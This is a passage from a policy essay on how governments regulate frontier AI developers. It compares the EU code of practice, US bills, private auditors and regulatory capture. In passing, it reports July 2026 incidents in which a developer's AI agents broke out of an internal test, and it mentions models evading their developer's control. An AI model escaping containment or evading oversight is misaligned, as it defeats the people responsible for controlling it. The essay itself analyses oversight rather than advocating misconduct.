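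The code of practice offers one way to meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with developers, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission and the member states judged it adequate in August 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to:

1. write a framework that covers at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
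2. define tiers of risk and say which tiers it would accept, and why;
3. give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
4. test each model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own framework, and report its reasons to the AI Office around the time of release.

Under the act, the company can sell the model without an official first approving its framework. The AI Office can object later, but the legal question is then whether the company met its statutory duties. In Braithwaite's design the approved framework is the law, whereas under the act it is closer to a safety case that the regulator may read after the model is on sale.

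Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among those that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. A company that does not sign still has the same duties and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission suggested that such a company could compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information.

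The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. During the preceding year, it had promised to treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or take it off the market, and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, and it is not yet clear how weak a framework the AI Office would tolerate.

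The act also has a gap, because it generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market, as Huijts points out. The incidents of July 2026 fell within this gap. A developer whose agents broke out of an internal test might therefore not have violated the act, even if the same agents would have had to meet every requirement above to be sold in Europe.

### The ARI blueprint

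Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a federal law in August 2026 that would combine a public register with an adequacy test. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

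Each developer would file its framework with a federal regulator, which would publish every framework in a catalogue. In the framework, the developer would have to explain how it tests for each listed danger, why those tests are sufficient, which results would lead it to act, when it would inform the government, and when it would stop development or release.

After the first round of filings, the regulator would set minimum standards and revise them at regular intervals. It would draw on the companies' frameworks, government tests and independent research, but make the final judgement itself. The minimum could never fall below that of the previous round. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if safety science improved, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. For instance, if a new filter blocked as many weapons requests as two old ones, the regulator could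 stop requiring the second filter, but could not accept a higher failure rate.

The government would check both compliance and adequacy. Accredited private verifiers might later help with compliance, but ARI would never let them judge adequacy, because that judgement influences what the next standards should require. Passing a review would not protect a developer from a lawsuit.

A standard that can only rise prevents the kind of retreat that Anthropic made from its promise to pause, but it may also discourage developers from offering more than the minimum. ARI wants a company to be able to prompt a higher minimum by showing that a stronger safeguard works. A developer might therefore leave a promising safeguard out of its framework, for fear of having to provide it forever. The risk is greatest in the first round, when the companies' own promises help to determine the starting level. A company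 with cheaper safeguards than its rivals might instead try to raise the minimum, because a higher one would cost its rivals more.

ARI's plan also covers dangers that an approved framework misses. In the earlier example, testers defeated a developer's filter a week before release, even though the developer had kept its promises. The coal-mine procedure would have been too slow to help, since an owner had 20 days just to object to a new rule. Under the plan, senior officials could halt the release at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A filter that fails nearly every time might be enough, if the government could also show that the model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

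### What happens if the regulator says no

A developer that submits a framework for approval will compare the burden of offering stronger commitments with the consequences of refusal. If the regulator finds the commitments inadequate, it refuses the framework and imposes a default standard. If that standard is mild, the developer has little reason to offer more.

Suppose a developer can choose among three packages of safeguards. The basic package costs $10 million a year and removes 20 per cent of the risk. The medium package costs $40 million and removes 60 per cent, and the strong one costs $90 million and removes 85 per cent. The next table shows the most the developer would agree to under four defaults if it cared only about cost. All the figures are invented.

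| Default if the regulator refuses | Yearly cost to the developer | Risk removed by the default | Most the developer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule at all | $0 | 0% | No package |
| Short general standard | $30 million | 30% | Basic |
| Strict general standard | $100 million | 60% | Strong |
| No release without approval | $500 million | 100% | Strong |

With the short standard as its default, the regulator cannot get the medium package, however good its adequacy test is, because the developer would rather pay $30 million to meet the standard than $40 million for the package. The regulator would reject the basic package as worse than the standard. The standard would therefore apply and reduce risk by 30 per cent, when the medium package would have reduced it by 60 per cent for another $10 million.

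The strict standard is a good default because it is a clumsy rule. The regulator wrote it for every company, so it costs this developer $100 million and removes no more risk than the medium package. The developer would rather spend $90 million on the strong package, and the regulator can insist on that package because it loses nothing by rejecting the medium one. The regulator can therefore obtain an 85 per cent reduction in risk with a default that achieves only 60 per cent. Ayres and Robert Gertner, writing about contract law in 1989, called a rule that is deliberately unattractive to one side a "penalty default".

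A ban on release could be an even stronger threat if the developer believes that the regulator would use it. But customers would lose a useful model, and ministers might want the tax revenue or fear falling behind another country. If the developer expects the regulator to give in after a week, the threat is worth much less than $500 million, and the developer may offer only the basic package.

Delay also weakens a default. The Australian codes that the Commissioner accepted in June 2023 took effect that December, and the standards for the two sections she refused took effect a year after that. Companies in those sections eventually faced stricter rules, but they first had an extra year with no enforceable code or standard of this kind. If the strict standard in the table took a year to take effect, a refusal would save the developer $100 million in the meantime. ARI avoids this problem because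 development or release would stop until the regulator and the developer had resolved any dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate.

In the coal mines, the default was whatever the arbitrators would decide, so an owner had no reason to accept a rule much stricter than mining engineers were likely to support. A European developer that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the act's general duties. If the code had proved inadequate, the Commission could have written rules for the whole industry. California has no default because no official there can refuse a framework.

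### Whether judging a framework takes as much expertise as writing one

If officials know enough to judge whether a framework is adequate, they arguably know enough to write the rules themselves. This design would then not reduce the expertise the state needs, and would only give companies the advantage of writing the first draft.

Finding a fault often seems to take less knowledge than writing a good rule. The eSafety Commissioner did not need to know how to build a search engine to see that the search engine code left out generative AI, which Google and Microsoft had announced publicly. The industry then worked out how to address the omission. She had to write the standards for the two other sections of the industry herself, which took about a year.

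Braithwaite found a similar difference in American mines, whose operators wrote their own plans for roofs, dust and ventilation. Officials told him that most approvals took a couple of days of one person's time, and about 90 per cent of dust plans were completed questionnaires. An innovative plan could take up to 30 days. Nearly all frontier AI frameworks would resemble the innovative plans. But if a dozen developers each filed one a year, and each framework took ten times as long to review as the most difficult mining plan, the regulator would still need fewer than 20 people to read them. ARI also thinks the government can acquire the competence, and expects the volume of continuous inspections to be the bigger problem.

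A regulator can also learn by comparing companies. Braithwaite cites injury rates at American coal companies, where Westmoreland Coal had 21 lost-workday cases for every 200,000 hours worked and United States Steel had 3. Officials could require Westmoreland's rules to be good enough to match United States Steel's record, and they would not have to invent a safety method themselves. AI catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison, but a regulator could compare developers' frameworks and ask each developer why it had left out a safeguard that a rival had promised. SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks suggests that this could raise standards considerably.

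A regulator that judges frameworks only by comparing them with each other will miss the weaknesses they share. All twelve frameworks scored badly on defining acceptable risk, so a regulator that used the best of them as its standard would have approved a framework that did this poorly. The regulator needs staff who could have written a decent framework themselves, because they have to notice what every company has left out.

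The regulator also needs expert staff to write the default standard. Without one, it has nothing to impose when it refuses a framework, and a developer that knows this can keep submitting the same weak draft. The design therefore requires more expertise than its supporters might hope, though officials don't have to write separate rules for every company. A legislature adopting it for AI would do well to have the default standard ready before any developer submits a framework.

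## Independence of the regulator and of those who judge for it

An official who refuses a weak framework will annoy the company that wrote it, and perhaps a minister who wants that company to invest in the country. A regulator therefore needs independence from both the firms it regulates and the government of the day, and it can have one without the other. A commissioner whom nobody can dismiss may still depend on developers for every fact about their models, and an agency with excellent testers may have to stop testing when a minister tells it to.

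Lawmakers can write part of this independence into a statute. The rest depends on the regulator's staff, information and conduct.

| | Formal guarantees | Independence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| From developers | Officials may not own shares in a developer or join one soon after leaving; developers cannot withhold the fees that fund the regulator | Staff who can test a model themselves, information that did not come through the company, a record of refusals |
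| From the government of the day | Fixed terms, removal only for misconduct or neglect, a budget set several years ahead | Leaders who have gone against ministers' wishes and kept their jobs |

Australia's eSafety Commissioner showed practical independence from industry when she refused two industry codes and wrote standards to replace them. No statute can make an official do that, but formal guarantees of independence affect how often it happens, because an official who can lose her job for refusing a weak code may approve it without being asked.

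### Where each design is open to pressure

Suppose a minister wants the model from the earlier example on sale before a trade summit. Its developer promised a filter and a monitoring system before release. A registrar has to check whether both are running, which is mostly a question of fact. If officials falsely said the monitoring system was running, an employee or a journalist could expose them, so the minister would have a better chance of success by asking the registrar not to inspect.

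A registrar still has some discretion over which breaches to pursue. SB 53, for example, does not require California's Attorney General to explain a decision not to pursue an allegation such as the Midas Project's. A legislature could reduce this discretion by making the registrar publish every complaint and its outcome.

However independent the registrar is, it can only judge whether a developer kept a promise that the developer wrote to suit itself.

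A regulator that negotiates a framework and then enforces it has to judge terms it agreed to. If a model causes harm although the developer kept every promise, the regulator cannot call the framework inadequate without admitting that it accepted bad terms. It may also forgive a breach to protect the next round of talks. Its officials have the advantage of knowing what both sides meant by an unclear clause, but outsiders cannot easily check their recollection. The regulator could give enforcement to staff who took no part in the negotiation and publish its reasons for accepting each framework. However, the negotiators and enforcers would still work for the same head, who would have to defend the framework in public.

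The duty-setting regulator needs discretion, expertise and money. Discretion means that an official under pressure from the minister can call a risk "acceptable", and no outsider can prove that she would otherwise have decided differently. Expertise is expensive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) takes about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. At that price a team of 50 would cost $50 million a year, excluding computing power. A regulator that pays much less will probably recruit people who hope to work for a developer later. A legislature that dislikes the regulator's decisions can also cut its budget without changing the duty.

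Registration best preserves the independence of the regulator's decisions, but those decisions do the least to protect the public. A state that chooses a substantive duty must do more to protect the independence of the people who apply it.

### The president's power to dismiss regulators

For most of the past century, the United States usually protected a regulator's independence by making it a commission whose members the president could not dismiss over policy. The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and Congress allowed the president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities", and Slaughter sued.

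On 29 June, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the restriction on removal violated the separation of powers. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Courts had at first applied the 1935 decision broadly to protect members of other boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

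Chief Justice Roberts defended the result on grounds of accountability, arguing that voters know whom to blame if the president controls everyone who executes the laws. He added that an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. The accountability argument has some force for AI, where a regulator may have to decide how large a risk the country should run. But a president who answers to voters every four years can still use the power to dismiss regulators to help a favoured company or punish one that has criticised him.

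The court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that, in a separate, narrow ruling, the court held that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case when Trump dismissed her. The possible exception rests on the central bank's resemblance to two national banks of the early republic, so an AI regulator could hardly claim it.

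A federal body that enforces safety frameworks would be executing the law whether it had written them or only registered them, so Congress could not protect its leaders from dismissal under either design. That strengthens the case for giving the body clear rules and limited discretion, and for leaving some enforcement to the states. The decision concerns federal officers, while the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are elected and can sue without the president's approval.

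### The restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In June 2026 the federal government stopped the release of frontier models without any law written for the purpose. According to Thomas, after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions through informal negotiations. Anthropic's most advanced models were out of use for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

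The government was acting as a negotiating regulator but had no registered text to enforce. The Cato Institute objects that the executive did not have to meet a threshold, apply known criteria, publish its reasons or face an appeal. It also cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, who said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Such a warning may lead a company to agree to a "voluntary" commitment because it fears a penalty that no statute describes. Cato's largest worry is censorship, since a president could call a model dangerous when he really objected to its political answers.

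Officials may have had a sound reason in June, including one they could not safely publish, but outsiders cannot tell. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and without published criteria, the company's critics and defenders can only guess whether that dispute affected the later decision. Using export controls made the decision harder to challenge, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim.

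### Who may stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would put such decisions under written rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, defined much as in SB 53. The procedure has four stages:

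1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
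4. The developer can challenge a final order before a federal court in Washington.

Only the Secretary could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other official, "including the President", could do so. This would prevent a repeat of June's improvised procedure, at least where the government gave that ground. But the president could still dismiss a Secretary for refusing to issue an order or for insisting on one. The bill also creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints that person and need only consult them before issuing an emergency order.

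The procedure only partly addresses Cato's complaints. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about a provisional order within three days, but would not have to publish it. Under this bill, Anthropic's suspension of nearly three weeks could therefore have begun and ended without publication or an ordinary court hearing.

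Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, according to CNA's summary of a Politico report of 16 October. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after June, but the rule would protect every developer from a vindictive official. It would also delay a suspension while the department prepares evidence for the judge.

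The ARI blueprint lies between the two bills, because officials could act at once but would need a court's approval after 72 hours. That seems the best compromise for an emergency. An official could stop a model that was already helping someone make a weapon, but could not block a company's product for six weeks as leverage in a negotiation about something else.

### Separating the tester from the enforcer

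Companies may share less information with a body that tests their models if it can also punish them, which is why Ritchie would keep Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separate from an enforcer. Separation also protects the quality of the findings. Scientists who only advise can report a worrying but uncertain result. If they knew that a bad result would stop a product worth billions of dollars, they might hesitate to report it until the evidence was overwhelming.

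In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to order them. Since 1975 the board has been separate from the transport department, so it can criticise the regulator as well as airlines.

In the United States, separation might restore some protection from dismissal. The Supreme Court said in *Slaughter* that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not fall under its rule. A body that only tested models and published results would fit that description better than one that issued fines or licences, though the court did not define the boundary.

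If AISI could never pass on what it learned, the enforcer would have to rely on developers' own reports and would be only formally independent of them. A workable division would let AISI keep ordinary findings confidential but require it to report an imminent danger, and would give the enforcer its own legal power to demand tests and documents. Separation from the enforcer would not make AISI independent of ministers, because the government created it inside the department that also promotes Britain's AI industry.

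OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the US Commerce Department, would carry out the evaluations. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

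The deadline prevents officials from delaying a product indefinitely, but it could also let a government end most evaluations by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law or overruling any finding. OpenAI asks for secure funding and competitive salaries, and wants new duties to wait until CAISI has the capacity for them. Congress could protect the evaluations better by extending the deadline automatically when the government has caused CAISI's lack of capacity.

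### Private judges

An independent verifier is a private body, accredited or registered by government, that reviews a developer's compliance, the adequacy of its framework, or both. Such a body can pay its staff more than the civil service does, and a president cannot dismiss them. Its independence from the developer depends on who pays it, who chooses it, what it reviews and who can overrule it.

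Illinois was the first American state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety. It checks the developer's compliance with the act and assesses its internal controls. The Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

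California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained protection against lawsuits over injuries its model caused. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would not have required any developer to have an audit.

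The idea of licensing private regulators is older than these bills. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

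| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer judges | Who can overrule the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer hires an auditor | Compliance with the act, internal controls | State enforcers decide whether to act on the audit |
| California SB 813, original form | Developer picks a designated body and pays it | Whether the model meets the body's safety standards | Attorney General can withdraw the designation |
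| California AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | Whatever the audit covers | Nobody repeats the audit; the state collects complaints |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer hires an auditor, whose fee may not depend on the result | Compliance with the framework | Courts, if federal or state attorneys general sue |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer hires one from those with a federal licence | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Under Secretary can order another assessment or revoke the licence |
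| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | The developer and its models | Commerce Department decides whether to go to court; a judge decides on suspension |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer hires the auditor; CAISI certifies separate technical assessors | Compliance, and technical questions such as progress towards AI that improves itself | Developer keeps the decision to release |
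| Thomas's industry body | The body employs its own examiners, with money from a levy on computing providers | Compliance with its rules, and safety tests of models | The body's board, then a federal agency, then the courts |
| Regulatory markets | Developer picks a licensed private regulator and pays it | Whether the developer meets the private regulator's rules | Government can revoke the licence |

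The auditor in the White House Accord would fit the Illinois row, except that no state enforcer stands behind it.

### When the developer hires its own judge

A ban on paying for a favourable result does not remove the incentive to give one. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $10 million a year for the next five years, or $150 million altogether. A harsh report on one client makes it 40 percentage points more likely to switch to a rival, so the expected loss is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million. A lenient report puts the verifier's licence at risk, and with it the whole $150 million. A verifier that cares only about money would be lenient if the chance of losing its licence were below about 13 per cent. These figures are invented, but the real market would also have few clients and large contracts.

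The threat to revoke a verifier's licence is weaker when few verifiers exist. If only two firms could assess a frontier model, revoking one firm's licence would leave every developer dependent on the other, so both firms would expect a warning before any revocation. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

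Esther Duflo and colleagues published a test of another remedy in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging a safety framework, and an AI auditor could tilt a judgement in the developer's favour without falsifying any number.

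Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, which is similar to the repeated measurements. A verifier would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes to a finished report before the government saw it. But the developer would still choose its verifier. Congress could remove most of the commercial pressure by having the government assign verifiers for fixed terms and pay them from a levy, as long as several verifiers were competent to examine each developer.

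Under the bill, lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers to be careful. A verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Probably no firm would take the work without some immunity, since one disaster could cost far more than the firm is worth. But the bill grants so much that a careless verifier would risk little except its licence.

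### Private judgement about acceptable risk

The annual audit under the FRONTIER Act applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned over $50 million in revenue during the past three years. The adequacy review covers only those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned over $5 billion. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes an earlier version in which one licensed verifier did both jobs and CAISI issued the licences. Splitting the work lets an ordinary audit firm check compliance while the verifier concentrates on whether the framework is adequate.

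Under the bill, mitigation is good enough if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The one-in-a-thousand disaster in the earlier example has an expected cost of $1 billion. If the developer forecast $5 billion of benefits, the model could pass without a $10 million safeguard that would have halved the danger. The British test of reasonable practicability would require that safeguard. The bill also calls for minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary could use to fill some of this gap.

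Under this definition, a private verifier decides how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. It has no special authority to do so, and it would depend heavily on the developer's forecasts of the benefits. Britain's business committee and ARI would both leave this decision to government. However, a president cannot order a private verifier to approve a model. Officials could keep both government control of the decision and this protection by publicly setting the acceptable risk themselves and leaving verifiers to estimate whether a model exceeds it.

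A verifier's objection would also have limited effect. After an adverse report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is adequate, and the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it hires no verifier, refuses access or fails to file its response. The bill sets no penalty for declining to make a recommended correction, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue an emergency order.

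Suppose a verifier finds that a filter fails half the time and that a disaster is possible but not imminent. The developer replies that it will improve the filter next year, and the verifier calls this inadequate. The developer could carry on until the Under Secretary's rules require more. But it would have to publish the report, with sensitive parts removed, which might worry its customers and help anyone who later sued it for negligence.

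An administration that disliked adequacy reviews could prevent them. The duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary never found an applicant suitable, the duty would never begin. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which CAISI would have to do the reviews itself.

### States as a second enforcer

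State attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss, could also enforce the FRONTIER Act if they opted in. But once the federal Attorney General sued a developer over a violation, no state could start its own case against that developer for the same violation, and any state case already under way would have to pause. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore block the states by suing first and settling cheaply.

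As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targeted. Developers would have had a single set of rules to follow, but the public would have lost the protection of several governments writing rules independently. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and OpenAI wants Congress to replace state rules on the same frontier risks.

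Trahan changed course on 19 November, when she released an outline that would make the federal rules a floor and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

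If federal law set only a floor, Illinois audits could continue even if a federal administration stopped enforcing the federal audit requirement. Developers would face more duplicate auditing, though common standards could reduce it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

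### An industry body modelled on FINRA

After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of any agency that might supervise AI, so Thomas wants most of the regulator's independence to come from a private board. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google has proposed a similar body for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC.

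Membership would be compulsory for American frontier developers. Members would elect some of the board, but governors with no material business ties to members would outnumber the industry's governors by two or three. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A levy on companies that sell computing power, within limits fixed by statute, would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Its examiners would audit developers throughout the life of each model, including models for internal use.

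Thomas relies partly on rivalry between developers to keep enforcement honest. A rule may burden one developer much less than another, so some member will usually want it enforced. Rivalry doesn't help with rules that all members dislike, such as a limit on how much risk any of them may take. He therefore lets the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the body does not respond adequately.

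Thomas's method of appointment gives industry a strong influence over who judges it. A new independent governor would need a majority among the industry governors as well as among the sitting independents. Thomas wants governors whom companies respect, but this rule would also let the companies' representatives block any candidate who seemed likely to be strict. Congress could keep the independent majority and drop this veto.

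The body could not be completely free of political control either. The private nondelegation doctrine limits the government power that Congress may give to private bodies, so the body's rules would need approval from an agency whose head the president could dismiss. The doctrine also limits enforcement. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision. In response, Thomas proposes limiting the agency's edits, requiring public reasons and allowing review by the courts.

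Even the board's protection from dismissal is uncertain. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of a board that oversees auditors as government officers because the government had created the board and the SEC appointed its members, even though Congress had called it a private corporation. Thomas suggests a statute could name the first independent governors of the AI body or have officials help select them. A court might then decide that these governors were also government officers, whom the president must be able to remove. Leaving the choice to the developers would reduce that legal risk, but they would then be choosing their own regulator.

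## How each design can be captured

Regulators may decide as the companies would like even when no minister threatens to dismiss them. People call such regulators captured, but they also use the word for any official who meets lobbyists and any rule that a company supports. A useful definition has to separate capture from ordinary influence, because officials need to hear what developers know about their models.

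### What counts as capture

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and gains most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate the phrase with him.

In Stigler's account, companies want to use the state's power to compel. They would usually rather have limits on new competitors than cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

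Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, but a group can gain from a rule it did nothing to bring about. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads can't easily explain that difference. But when Stigler compared all the states, he also found that those with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as legislatures would if they were protecting their roads.

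Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. what the public interest requires, stated so that evidence could prove the account wrong;
2. that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
3. that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

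A motive or a benefit is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss real cases, but think that false diagnoses are more common. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American example, does not clearly pass the third part of the test.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm. If lobbying weakens the rule until it prevents only $5 billion, the public still gains $3 billion, and the capture is weak. If the rule prevents only $1 billion, the public would do better to abolish or replace it, and the capture is strong. Stigler worried about rules that keep rivals out, but companies can also capture a regulator to loosen its rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture".

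### How companies gain influence

The earliest opportunity for capture comes when legislators write the statute. A company that persuades them to drop a safety duty, cap the fines or leave the agency short of staff may never need to influence the agency itself.

The prospect of a later job in industry may influence a regulator's officials. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior post at the cable company Comcast after casting pivotal votes in several decisions favourable to the industry. Carpenter and Moss treat cases like this as plausible examples of capture, but not as proof of it. An official may go easy on a future employer, or may build a reputation for strictness because companies will pay for someone who knows how to satisfy a strict regulator.

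Dependence on industry information is harder to avoid. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, companies' greater knowledge and their concentrated resources make AI especially prone to capture. Officials who recognise the limits of their knowledge consult experts, many of whom work for the companies. A registrar relies on developers for evidence that they kept their commitments. A regulator enforcing a safety duty also relies on them for evidence of how dangerous their models are, which is harder to check.

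Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railways. Olney wrote that the older the Interstate Commerce Commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although Olney was only predicting it. Carpenter and Moss count a shared outlook as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

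### Whether registration is capture by design

In the registration model, a developer may not need any of these routes. The case against the model rests on three premises:

1. The developer decides what its framework contains.
2. Where its interests differ from the public's, it will choose terms that suit itself.
3. The registrar cannot refuse those terms on the merits.

If all three are true, even an honest and well-funded registrar will enforce rules that favour the developer.

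State-written rules may also originate with the industry, which is the best reply to the premise about authorship. A regulator with full power over the content can copy what the industry gives it, so stopping companies from writing the rules themselves may change little. Researchers could test this by comparing an agency's final rules with the documents companies had submitted beforehand. If the rules contained few requirements that companies had opposed, it would matter little who formally wrote them.

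The premise about self-interest is too simple, because developers have sometimes made promises that could seriously hurt their business. Anthropic's pledge to pause was one, though its withdrawal suggests that the premise holds best for the promises that would hurt a developer most. Following many frameworks for several years would give better evidence, by showing whether developers keep burdensome safeguards that mainly protect outsiders when rivals abandon theirs.

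Under pure registration, the registrar cannot refuse weak commitments, but a legislature can set a minimum standard and let the registrar refuse anything below it. The number of refusals and how much each company's second draft improves are then useful evidence of whether the registrar has been captured. Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained a better search engine code by refusing the first one.

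Even if all three premises hold, registration is not necessarily capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A legislature that had no AI law and chose registration has not moved policy away from the public interest, and may have moved it closer. But if companies pressed the legislature to choose registration instead of a better duty, they may have captured the statute without capturing the registrar that enforces it.

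### Whether discretion attracts capture

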